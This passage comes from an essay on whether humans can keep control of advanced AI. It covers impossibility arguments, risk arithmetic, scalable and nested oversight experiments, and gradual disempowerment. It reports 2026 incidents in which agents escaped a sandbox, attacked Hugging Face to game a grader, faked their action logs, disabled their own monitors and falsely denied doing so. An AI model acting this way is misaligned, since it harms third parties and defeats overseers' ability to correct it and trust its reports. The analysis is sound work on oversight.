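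Russell's objection to fixed objectives also applies to defining safety. Alfonseca and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a perfectly reliable set of control rules already exists. People might do better to prove something narrower, such as that a machine can't alter its own off switch. Such a proof would be valuable, but it wouldn't show that anyone would know when to use the switch.

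### Yampolskiy's perpetual safety machine

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the much stronger claim that less intelligent agents "can't permanently control more intelligent agents". He compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments about AI from Lex Fridman's podcast, including this one. In their reconstruction, Yampolskiy argues as follows:

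- A perpetual motion machine is physically impossible, and permanent control of a superintelligence would be a "perpetual safety machine".
- To guarantee safety, people would have to write the most complex software ever made without a single bug, and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. Nobody has ever done this with complex software.
- AI systems will keep learning, will eventually modify themselves, and will encounter malicious people.
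- Existential disasters allow no second chance, unlike ordinary failures of computer security.
- Formal verification never reaches complete certainty. A machine that modifies itself could also store parts of its code elsewhere, which would make any guarantee about it impossible to maintain.

Koçak and colleagues classify the comparison with perpetual motion as a definition. The comparison adds little to the argument. Physicists reject perpetual motion machines because they would violate the laws of thermodynamics, which have extensive experimental support. Nobody has found a comparable law that prevents a less intelligent party from controlling a more intelligent one.

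The claim about bugs is better, but it sets too high a standard, since people only need to avoid failures they can't recover from, and most bugs don't cause those. A bank can run for decades on imperfect software without going bankrupt. Yampolskiy could reply that the bank's software isn't searching for its own bugs, while a superintelligence might be, and could escape through a flaw that had been harmless for years. This makes permanent control look very difficult, although it doesn't show that every system must contain such a flaw.

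Self-modification is a serious problem for proofs of safety, because an invariant has to hold through every step, including those in which the machine rewrites itself. People could try to prove in advance that every permitted rewrite preserves the invariant, or require a new proof before each one. Code stored elsewhere poses a similar problem. Kang and Kim note that a sandbox, a closed environment for running a program, can block only what passes through its monitor, so its designers have to show that every route out goes through the monitor. That could be extremely hard, but Yampolskiy's argument does not show that it is impossible.

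*On Controllability of AI* also claims that nobody can show that a non-deterministic system, one whose next step isn't fixed in advance, is completely safe. As a general claim this is false, because the robot on the track moves at random and yet, in the model, can never reach position 7. The claim is more plausible for large real-world systems, where nobody can list all the possible moves.

In a later article, Yampolskiy (2022) is more careful. He says that the possibility of controlling superintelligence "has not been formally established", and offers arguments and evidence that people can't fully control advanced AI. Both claims may be correct, but the lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't prove it impossible, and people don't fully control anything else either, as Chin and colleagues argued.

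LeCun reached the opposite conclusion on the same podcast. He expects developers to improve AI gradually and to find countermeasures as problems appear. For example, a personal AI assistant could block another AI's attempts at persuasion, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. According to Koçak and colleagues, LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about the current state of the technology, and both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how quickly more capable AI will arrive and whether people will be able to recover from its failures. These are forecasts rather than theorems, so evidence about AI can count for or against them.

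### Aguirre and the slow chief executive

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, makes a more detailed case in *Control Inversion* (2025). He argues that as AI becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, it will increasingly take power from people instead of giving power to them. For people to have "meaningful human control" over a system, he requires five things:

- comprehensibility, so that people can understand the system;
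- goal modification, so that they can change what it is trying to do;
- behavioral boundaries, so that there are things it will not do;
- decision override, so that they can reverse its choices;
- emergency shutdown, so that they can turn it off.

These powers are close to what people would need for dominance, although dominance also depends on which people have them. Aguirre gives three arguments that people could not have such powers over a superintelligence.

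One of Aguirre's arguments is that control is adversarial. People would be in conflict with something faster, more strategic and more capable, and he thinks whatever constraints they began with would not last. This seems too strong, because a big enough initial advantage can outweigh a difference in skill. The best chess programs can beat any human in an even game, but a competent player with a full set of pieces would beat a program that had only its king. Aguirre's argument therefore needs the further claim that people's advantages would be too small, or that people would give them away. It also assumes that the machine's goals differ from people's, which Russell's proposals are meant to prevent.

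Another argument applies even to a perfectly aligned machine. Aguirre imagines a human chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the speed of the company. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in the newsletter *Import AI 435* that the staff would mean well but couldn't wait for decisions, so they would find bureaucratic ways around the executive until the company effectively ran itself. Clark finds the analogy "quite persuasive".

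The analogy of a company that runs about 50 times faster than its executive is persuasive about daily management, but less so about control at a higher level. If the executive reviewed the company every week, about 350 days of company time would pass between reviews. Shareholders often meet only once a year, and they can still replace the managers. But they depend on accountants to tell them what the managers have done and on courts to enforce their decisions, and both work at the same speed as the company. People overseeing a superintelligence would need accountants and courts that could keep up with it, and those would probably have to be AI systems too.

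People could also run the machine more slowly, but they might not want to if their competitors ran theirs at full speed. Aguirre's argument about society is that competitive races, economic pressure to delegate, and AI that can spread by itself all undermine strong controls. This describes the present well, but people can change some of these conditions, so the argument can't show that control is impossible.

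Aguirre partly accepts this. He writes that a technical route to a controlled superintelligence "might theoretically exist" if developers used formally verified systems, took extreme care and expanded capabilities gradually. That would require them to reverse nearly all their current priorities. His conclusion is therefore a forecast about where current practices lead, although he says he will demonstrate that control is essentially unattainable.

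Clark thinks such forecasts are becoming harder to rebut, because problems that Aguirre and others predicted years ago have now appeared in real systems. Their appearance is good evidence that the problems are real, but weaker evidence that they can't be solved.

### How safe is safe enough to last forever?

Permanent control is much harder than temporary control, even if no theorem rules it out. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that people lose control and can never regain it. After 69 years, they would be more likely than not to have lost it. The chance that they keep control for 100 years is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and for 500 years it is about 0.7%.

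Making the risk ten times smaller helps for a long time but not forever. With a yearly risk of 0.1%, control has a 61% chance of lasting 500 years, but less than a 0.01% chance of lasting 10,000. Under any constant yearly risk, however small, the chance that control lasts falls toward zero over time.

A falling risk can give a different result. Suppose the yearly risk is 1% for the first decade and halves every decade after that. The chance that control lasts forever is then about 82%. Of the 18% chance of eventual failure, 16 percentage points fall in the first 30 years.

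In general, let *p*₁ be the chance of losing control for good in the first year, *p*₂ the chance of losing it in the second year if it survived the first, and so on. The chance of keeping it forever is

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…

As long as failure is never certain in any single year, this product is greater than zero exactly when the sum *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + … is finite. Because 1 − *p* is never greater than e^(−*p*), the chance of survival is at most e raised to minus the sum of the risks, which falls to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the risks after some year add up to less than 1. The chance of ever failing after that year is at most their total, so some chance of lasting forever remains. In the halving example, the risks 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … add up to 0.2, so the chance of survival is at most e^(−0.2), or about 0.82.

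It isn't enough for the risk to keep falling towards zero. If it is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on, the sum still grows without limit, although very slowly.

| Yearly risk of losing control for good | Chance of lasting 100 years | 500 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 37% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 0.1% every year | 90% | 61% | 0% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 95% | 93% | 0% |
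| 1%, halving every decade | 82% | 82% | 82% |

Under the third pattern, control is certain to fail eventually but has about an 87% chance of lasting a million years, which is longer than the human species has existed so far. Most people would prefer this to the last pattern if they cared mainly about the next few hundred generations. Russell's demand for power "forever" is therefore stricter than anyone needs in practice.

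Nobody knows the actual yearly risk, so these figures are only illustrations. Yampolskiy is right that a small, constant risk makes failure almost certain in the long run. But to conclude that permanent control is impossible, he would also have to show that people can't make the risk fall quickly enough.

### What could make the risk keep falling?

People might learn from the failures they survive, as LeCun expects, and eliminate one danger after another. But if AI keeps becoming more capable, new dangers could appear faster than people can deal with the old ones. For the risk to fall indefinitely, something would have to protect human control against every new technology, generation and rival.

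In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could let people build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They say important features of the future become locked in when the number of ways they might still turn out falls sharply.

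An institution would need to preserve its values, keep acting on them and defend itself. Finnveden and colleagues think preserving the values would be fairly easy. Later readers can disagree about what laws and scriptures mean, but an institution could store a whole artificial mind and ask it to judge new situations. Digital error correction could keep it intact for millions or even billions of years, and copies in many places would protect it from local accidents.

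The AI systems that ran the institution might still change as they learned. To prevent this, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind for each important decision, or regularly reset systems that did routine work. It could also have many copies vote. Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of having drifted from the original values. If the copies drift independently, the chance that most of them have drifted is 2.8% with three copies and only about 0.03% with eleven. Adding copies can make the risk fall very quickly, as permanence requires. Adding copies doesn't help if they all have the same flaw, because they will all make the same mistake.

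Finnveden and colleagues also suppose that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up the institution and let it defend itself. It could then build enough loyal AI to outnumber any opponents, and watch everyone closely enough to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power. Natural disasters would pose little threat to a civilisation that could copy itself across planets. The main remaining dangers would be aliens, eventually running out of usable resources, and physical events that affected the whole universe.

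They claim only that this is feasible, not likely. The evidence is thin because no institution has lasted even a small fraction of a million years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case that this century could be the most important in history, and he calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

A more direct objection is that this kind of stability would depend on AI, so people would have to solve the control problem before lock-in could keep them in control. Machines would interpret the institution's values, check one another for drift and suppress its rivals. Finnveden and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to align AGI, though they suspect that people could work it out with enough time and effort. If people failed and kept building more capable systems anyway, they could be permanently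 disempowered.

Their argument also mostly concerns roughly human-level AI. They think superintelligence makes no important difference to it, which may be true of storing values and surviving disasters but is less clearly true of control. An institution staffed by human-level AI would have to restrain any superintelligence that appeared, or prevent anyone from building one. If superintelligences ran it instead, people would depend on the superintelligences' motives.

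People could still keep a real say by locking in a procedure rather than a list of values. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution could be stable against everything except the decisions of certain people. For example, a constitution might let humanity change any policy by a vote, while AI systems stopped anyone from abolishing the vote. Dominance requires a lasting ability to change top-level goals, and people would have that ability for as long as the AI systems kept complying with the votes.

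Even then, somebody would have to decide who could vote and what the machines should do if voters wanted to give up the vote. An institution designed to last a million years would preserve bad decisions as reliably as good ones. Finnveden and colleagues warn that a stable institution with badly chosen, inflexible values could be an existential risk, and that an extreme version might halt progress in philosophy to keep its values from drifting.

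## Can people supervise systems more capable than themselves?

The long-lasting institution imagined by Finnveden and colleagues would rely on AI systems to check one another, but people would still have to judge whether the checking worked, and so would be supervising work they couldn't do themselves. People often manage to supervise each other this way. A homeowner who knows nothing about wiring can hire an electrician, pay an inspector to look over the job, and see whether the lights come on.

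The AI version of this problem is called scalable oversight. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes it as reliably supervising AI systems that may be more capable than whoever evaluates them. Most other methods of control depend on solving it, since people have to notice an error before they can correct it.

### Why the supervisor can be weaker

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Working out by hand which two numbers multiply to give 8,051 takes a while, but anyone can quickly confirm that 83 × 97 is right. A computer can check a formal proof in the same way, however clever its author was. A lot of important work is harder to check. An economic plan may take twenty years to produce results, and even then nobody will know how a different plan would have turned out.

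A supervisor can also get help from other AI systems. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. A judge working alone might not find the flaw in an argument, but the opposing system can win by pointing it out.

Supervisors can also set the rules. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) uses a counting game in which two players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The player who goes first can always win by saying 1 and then bringing the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21, so a child who knew this strategy and went first would beat a superintelligence every time.

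In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues tested "weak-to-strong generalisation", using a weak model's supervision to bring out useful behaviour in a stronger one. This can work because the stronger model may already be able to do the task, so the weak model only has to indicate what people want. But the weak model's guidance may contain systematic errors, which the stronger model could learn.

The more recent *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) gives the weak model an easier job, which is to criticise the strong model's answers without having to solve the task or grade the whole answer. Similarly, a reader who couldn't draft a contract might still notice that two clauses contradict each other. The strong model's results improved both when it received critiques while answering questions and when researchers used the critiques in training. After each round of training, the strong model made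 new kinds of mistakes, so the weak model wrote new critiques.

These results come from benchmarks, where researchers can measure whether the answers improved. They are encouraging about catching honest mistakes, but a critic would have a harder job if the stronger model were trying to hide something.

### Having enough responses

Ashby's law of requisite variety, which Chin and colleagues use in their account of control, limits how weak a supervisor can be. "Variety" is the number of different things a system can do or that can happen to it. In the law's simplest form, a controller needs a different response for every disturbance that calls for one.

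Suppose a machine can go wrong in 12 ways, and each fault needs its own remedy. An operator with three remedies can correct at most three of the faults, and being clever won't help with the other nine. The operator also has to tell the faults apart. If the same warning light comes on for all 12, even an operator with 12 remedies has to guess which one to use.

The operator could reduce the number of things that can go wrong, perhaps by disconnecting the machine from other equipment, or use a remedy that works for many faults. If the only aim is to prevent damage, an off switch may deal with all 12. The law therefore doesn't rule out people controlling something more intelligent than they are, because they need an answer only to the things it can do that would defeat their goals.

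But an off switch also stops the useful work, and someone has to press it in time. AI helpers can react faster and respond in more ways, though people then have to supervise the helpers.

### How much a head start is worth

Chess ratings give a rough idea of how a difference in ability affects the result of a contest. In the Elo system, a player rated *d* points below an opponent has an expected score of

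1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. The weaker player scores about 24% at a gap of 200 points, 9% at 400 and 1% at 800. Only the gap matters. As *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) explains, Elo ratings measure strength on a logarithmic scale, so each extra 400 points means ten times the strength.

A handicap can make up for some of this gap. Suppose the stronger player starts without a rook, and this is worth 600 points to the weaker player. The real value would depend on the players.

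| Rating gap | Weaker player's score in an even game | Score with a 600-point head start |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24% | 91% |
| 400 | 9% | 76% |
| 800 | 1% | 24% |
| 1,200 | 0.1% | 3% |

If the stronger player starts without a rook, the weaker player is the favourite at a rating gap of 400 points but not at 800. A fixed handicap eventually stops being enough if the stronger player keeps improving.

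In chess, a large enough handicap stops even the best player from winning, because no one can checkmate with only a king. People supervising AI would ideally have advantages of this kind, but it can be hard to tell whether they do. An AI on a sealed computer may seem just as powerless until it finds a way out that the designers missed.

### Testing weak guards against strong opponents

Engels and colleagues measured how ability affects oversight by having language models play games against each other. One side, the Guard, tried to maintain oversight, and the other, Houdini, tried to defeat it. They took each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which models' answers people prefer. They used the game results to give each model separate Elo ratings as Guard and as Houdini.

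They expected a model's rating in a game to stay low until the model was capable enough to play, then rise with general ability, and level off once more ability no longer helped. The counting game roughly followed this pattern, because the best models found the winning strategy and had nothing left to learn. Engels and colleagues then tried four games that were closer to real oversight:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one secret enemy among them by discussion and voting. More capable models were better in both roles, but ability helped the villagers more.
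- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge picks the winner. More capable judges did better on most of the question sets, while more capable debaters were no better at winning.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a harmful flaw in a program and another inspects it. Even the best attackers barely won half their games against the weakest inspectors, but ability helped attackers much more than inspectors.
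- In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and another plays its monitor. A third model narrates five simulated months and decides whether the AI escaped. More capable monitors did better, but more capable escapers didn't.

In Backdoor Code, the more capable attackers were more likely to produce a flaw that worked but were no better at hiding their flaws, so the result is less alarming than it looks. The Wargames result may also be misleading, because the models all tried similar strategies, and a story about escaping is much easier to produce than an actual escape.

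### Chains of overseers

Developers hope to supervise very capable systems in stages. A trusted model would supervise a slightly stronger one, and if this succeeded, people would trust the stronger model and use it to supervise the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight and work out how many stages are best.

Using more stages makes each gap smaller, but it also creates more opportunities to fail, because every stage has to succeed. Suppose the final system is 800 points more capable than the first supervisor, and the rules give the supervisor a 600-point head start at every stage. By the Elo formula, the chances are as follows:

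| Number of stages | Gap at each stage | Chance that a given stage succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 400 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 200 | 91% | 68% |
| 8 | 100 | 95% | 65% |

Four stages are much better than one, but eight are slightly worse than four. Without the head start, adding stages doesn't help. A single stage would succeed about 1% of the time, and two stages 0.8%. Engels and colleagues prove that one stage is best when the rules favour neither side and both sides gain equally from greater ability. Adding stages can therefore increase the benefit of a good starting advantage, but can't replace it.

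They then estimated how well chains would work in their four games when the final system was 400 points above the first supervisor in general ability. Even with the best number of stages, oversight succeeded 13.5% of the time in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. In Debate it succeeded 51.7% of the time, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. Oversight generally succeeded less often as the gap grew.

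These rates are far too low to rely on, but they aren't forecasts for real systems. The games were simple, and the researchers told the models to be deceptive instead of training them to be. The flaws in Backdoor Code were often obvious to people, who might have been better inspectors than the models. The calculation also treats the stages as independent, but a supervisor that missed a flaw in its successor might pass the same blind spot on to later systems, or a later stage might catch an earlier mistake.

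Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight so that the rules favour the supervisor and greater ability helps the supervisor more than its opponent. They also point out that the overall risk depends on how often people take it. At a 10% chance of permanent loss of control per generation of AI, the chance of still being in control would fall to half in a little over three years if a new generation came every six months, but in 13 years if one came every two years.

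### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

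OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and set up a message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, so they looked for ways to trick the automatic grader into passing them. Most of those that joined the attack did so to learn how the grader worked.

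The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their own actions because they thought the grader would read them. METR found faked results in about 7% of the records it examined. These were small, obvious tests, but METR couldn't rule out better fakes that it had missed.

The messages averaged roughly ten a minute, so no person could have followed them all. METR's investigators couldn't read them all afterwards either, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack. Their search for faked records missed several cases, including some by the agent that had started the message board. Investigators could go back over the records, but people supervising agents as they work may have only one chance to notice a problem.

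According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the failure was due more to missing supervision than to weak supervision. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, but hadn't run them on this test. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. OpenAI also found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT.

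People missed warnings as well. An internal team noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand its importance. More intelligent supervisors might not have helped much, since someone had already seen the problem and the organisation failed to act.

The agents also got past a barrier that OpenAI had tested. OpenAI believed their environment was secure, but the agents escaped by combining several previously unknown weaknesses. OpenAI had a head start over these agents but overestimated how much that would help.

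Other companies have had similar problems. The Decoder reports that Anthropic described agents escaping from closed environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI reported two cases in which agents interfered with supervision during ordinary programming work. On 3 October an agent repairing a testing system switched off automatic alerts to the security team. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) explains that someone had earlier told the agent not to send messages while it searched the company's chat system. The agent treated this as a reason to stop the alerts too.

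In a case discovered on 6 October, another agent was moving a program and removed its monitor so that the program would match an existing example. The agent then told the user it hadn't removed the monitor. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring turned off.

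Both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, then took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI suggested this could be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation. The false denial is the most worrying part, because supervisors often have to rely on what an agent reports about its work. It doesn't prove that the agent was trying to escape supervision, since the agent could have been covering up a mistake or could have described its work wrongly without meaning to deceive.

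Supervision worked better with GPT-6.1 Astra, the deceptive model that OpenAI scrapped in September. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model also went beyond its instructions without checking with anyone. Testers found both problems before the planned October release, and OpenAI gave up a product it had described as state of the art.

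WGAU's *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on why this is hard to fix. Developers want a model to stay within the scope of its task but also to keep working when it meets an obstacle. Jain said the model had regressed in honesty and in staying within scope, so greater capability hadn't made it easier to supervise.

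### Were the agents just doing their tasks?

A less alarming view of these incidents is that the agents were trying too hard to do what people had asked. OpenAI's account of the July attack largely supports this view. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents had no good way to give up, and OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded cheating.

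Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They were mainly trying to fool an automatic grader, which they had misunderstood. The grader never made the check they were trying to get around, so none of their work on Hugging Face improved their scores. Some agents refused to join the attack because they thought it was unethical, and others hindered each other.

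People could also still stop the agents. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. After a security alert on 19 July, OpenAI began shutting down the test. It later locked away the model mainly responsible and paused some of its training. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents could have prevented these measures.

This is good evidence that people hadn't permanently lost control, but it is less reassuring about the agents' motives. Attacking another company to get a better test score is a harmful way to pursue a task, which is what Bostrom and Russell warned about. Many of the agents understood that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway.

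Shutting an agent down also doesn't undo what it has already done. By the time OpenAI stopped the test, the agents had obtained private data and passwords from Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that an agent may finish an action before the monitor detects a problem. People can usually repair the damage from a stolen password, but they couldn't undo the release of a dangerous virus.

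### From these agents to a superintelligence

The incidents show that AI agents can undermine supervision in pursuit of ordinary tasks, without anyone telling them to. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens. OpenAI had deliberately reduced its safeguards for the July test, so the agents' behaviour there is a poor guide to how they behave for customers. But the public can only learn about incidents that someone has detected. If more capable agents hid their actions better, the number of reported incidents could fall even as the actual number rose.

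The effect of a much larger gap in ability on the contest is also hard to predict. Engels and colleagues drew their trends from existing language models, and nobody knows whether those trends continue for far more capable ones. People might find a form of oversight like the counting game, in which extra intelligence gives the AI no advantage. That seems more likely for narrow tasks with clear answers, such as checking proofs, than for judging whether a plan for the world economy is wise.

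Supervisors can currently read what many agents are thinking, which is very useful. The agents in the July incident wrote openly about cheating, and METR noticed that they seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, even while trying to fake records of their actions. A superintelligence planning a treacherous turn might reason in a form that people couldn't read, or write what its supervisors wanted to see.

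AI monitors may help close the gap, and developers already use them. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system in which an OpenAI model reads the reasoning and actions of the company's coding agents after each session and sends suspicious cases to people. This lets a few people oversee far more work than they could read themselves. But a monitor built like the agents it watches may share their flaws or deliberately leave suspicious cases unreported.

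Developers can test for this by planting known misbehaviour and seeing how much of it the monitor catches. Such tests become less informative when the agents are much more capable than the people designing the tests, because people can plant only the kinds of misbehaviour they can think of. OpenAI says it will slow capability development when necessary to keep its monitoring ahead of the risks. That would give supervisors time to improve, but only if they could tell when they were falling behind.

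## Could people lose power without any AI seizing it?

Even if supervisors caught every disobedient AI, people could still lose power to obedient ones. Suppose two banks use the same AI to judge loan applications. One has its staff review every decision, and the other lets the AI decide. If the AI judges loans better than the reviewers, the second bank lends faster, employs fewer people and loses less money. The first bank has to drop its reviews or lose its customers. The directors of both banks can still overrule the AI, but after ten years without reviewers, they may have nobody who can tell when they should.

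Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence through many small transfers of work and decisions like these, with no seizure of power. A short version of the argument appears in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*:

1. AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions.
2. People will therefore give most decisions to AI wherever competence matters.
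3. AI systems will often be able to take further decisions that nobody gave them, by manipulating the situation.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, people will lose control of the future.
5. A future that people don't control will be bad by human standards.

The argument doesn't depend on the claim about manipulation, because competition could transfer most decisions to AI even without manipulation. The claim that people lose control once AI makes most decisions is weaker, since people can keep control at a higher level, as a delivery company does when it leaves the driving to its drivers. AI Impacts also gives the counterargument that people already own software far better than they are at many tasks and don't seem to have lost power to it.

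In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain how people might lose their influence over large institutions. They think people exert this influence deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because economies, cultures and governments can't function without human work and cooperation. The second kind is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. AI that could do nearly all the work would remove it and weaken the deliberate kind too.

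### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. People can reliably buy coffee because they have money, and they have money mostly because somebody needs their work. If AI did that work, wages would stop giving people a say in what the economy produces. Strikes would lose their force, and an industry that decent people refused to join could use competent AI instead.

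People could start losing influence before AI is able to replace them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms and students have less reason to invest in skills they expect AI to replace, and the resulting shortage of skilled people increases the need for AI. In their simplified model, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete. Rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that workers would keep their influence.

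People could lose power even as they grow richer. Suppose people direct 90% of a country's economic activity, and AI-run firms direct the other 10% with no real human guidance. If the human part grows by 5% a year and the AI part by 20%, after 20 years people will be more than two and a half times as rich but will direct only 38% of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their more extreme case, absolute disempowerment, AI-run firms outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

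### Culture

Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them. Some spread because they are useful, such as recipes and currency. Others exploit human weaknesses, but the harm they could do has been limited, because a belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and discussed most of a society's stories and arguments, they could keep a harmful idea going without healthy human believers. They could also try new versions of it faster than people could learn to resist them.

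Kulveit and colleagues give a small, early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this text went into the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney spread partly because models could easily reproduce it, though it did little harm.

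Human culture could flourish in one sense and still become marginal. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but whose cultures have little influence on the states these peoples live in.

### The state

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight, so even rulers who dislike democracy have had some reason to educate their subjects and avoid enraging them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that investment in education and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies within about two generations.

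Officials and soldiers can also refuse orders. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. An army of obedient machines would remove this check, and AI surveillance could stop a protest before it grew. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders will inevitably conclude that AI should replace human operators because it is faster and potentially cheaper. It suggests that each country might do best to insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons.

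A government's incentives could change while its constitution stayed the same. Suppose a country has a national income of 1,000, of which 600 is wages, and taxes all income at 30%. A health and schooling programme costs 40 a year, and wages would be 25% lower without it. AI then triples national income, but wages fall to 150.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 1,000 | 3,000 |
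| Wages | 600 | 150 |
| Tax revenue | 300 | 900 |
| Share of revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 5% |
| Revenue that the programme brings in | 45 | 11 |
| Share of yearly revenue from wages that a month-long general strike would cost the state | 5% | 0.4% |

Before AI, the programme brings in more than it costs, so even a selfish government would keep it. After AI, it loses 29 a year. The government can afford the programme more easily than before, but now has a reason to keep it only if it wants to help its citizens or fears being voted out.

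The obvious remedy is for the government to share the money. If it paid out 500 of its 900, people's income from wages and payments would rise from 420 after tax to 605. They would be much better off, but 83% of that income would come from the government, which could threaten to withhold it. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, because people have protected themselves from the economy by relying more on the government, while their influence over the government is weakening too.

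Oil states are the nearest existing comparison. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the tokens that AI systems process, argues that such states have little incentive to look after their people, and that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The claim about poverty is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich, but a government can pay people generously and still give them little say. Norway is a better counterexample. It was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall, although Norway still needs its people's work and taxes.

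### Letting the machine do it

People could also lose power by becoming less able to govern. Russell worries that they may end up as "lotus eaters", growing feebler as machines take over the management of civilisation. He refers to E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, whose characters live alone in underground rooms where a worldwide Machine supplies their food, air, music and conversation. They come to worship the Machine, and nobody understands the whole of it any more. When it begins to fail, they complain and then get used to the faults, and they die when it stops.

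A well-aligned AI might refuse to let people lose power this way. Russell imagines machines that stand back and make people do things for themselves, as a good parent lets a child tie its own shoes. But people choose which machines to build. Because effort is tiring, they might ask for a machine that helps slightly more than a well-aligned AI would choose to, and then for another, and customers would probably prefer these machines too.

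People can lose a skill without losing power. Few people can navigate by the stars now, but satellite navigation makes it easier for everyone to go where they want. The skills that matter for keeping power are the ones people need to judge what the machines are doing and to manage without them for a while.

### An off switch that nobody dares to use

Those skills matter most when people want to turn a system off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) includes human dependence among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough. Even if the switch works and the machine doesn't resist, a government may not dare stop a system that runs its hospitals.

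The more people depend on an AI system, the less power they gain from being able to shut it down. Suppose officials suspect that a system is about to cause 1,000 units of damage. If shutting it down would cause 20 units, they should do so when they think the chance of the larger damage is above 2%. If the country has come to rely on the system and shutdown would cause 500 units, they should wait until the chance is above 50%. Once shutdown would cause more than 1,000 units, they would do better to leave the system running even if they were certain of the damage, so being able to shut it down would no longer give them any power over that danger.

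An AI that defers to people doesn't solve this. People would have to limit the disruption a shutdown would cause, for example by using several unrelated systems, keeping trained staff in reserve and practising without the AI. These measures cost money every year and seem wasteful until they're needed, so competing firms and governments would be tempted to cut them.

### Would owners and voters let it happen?

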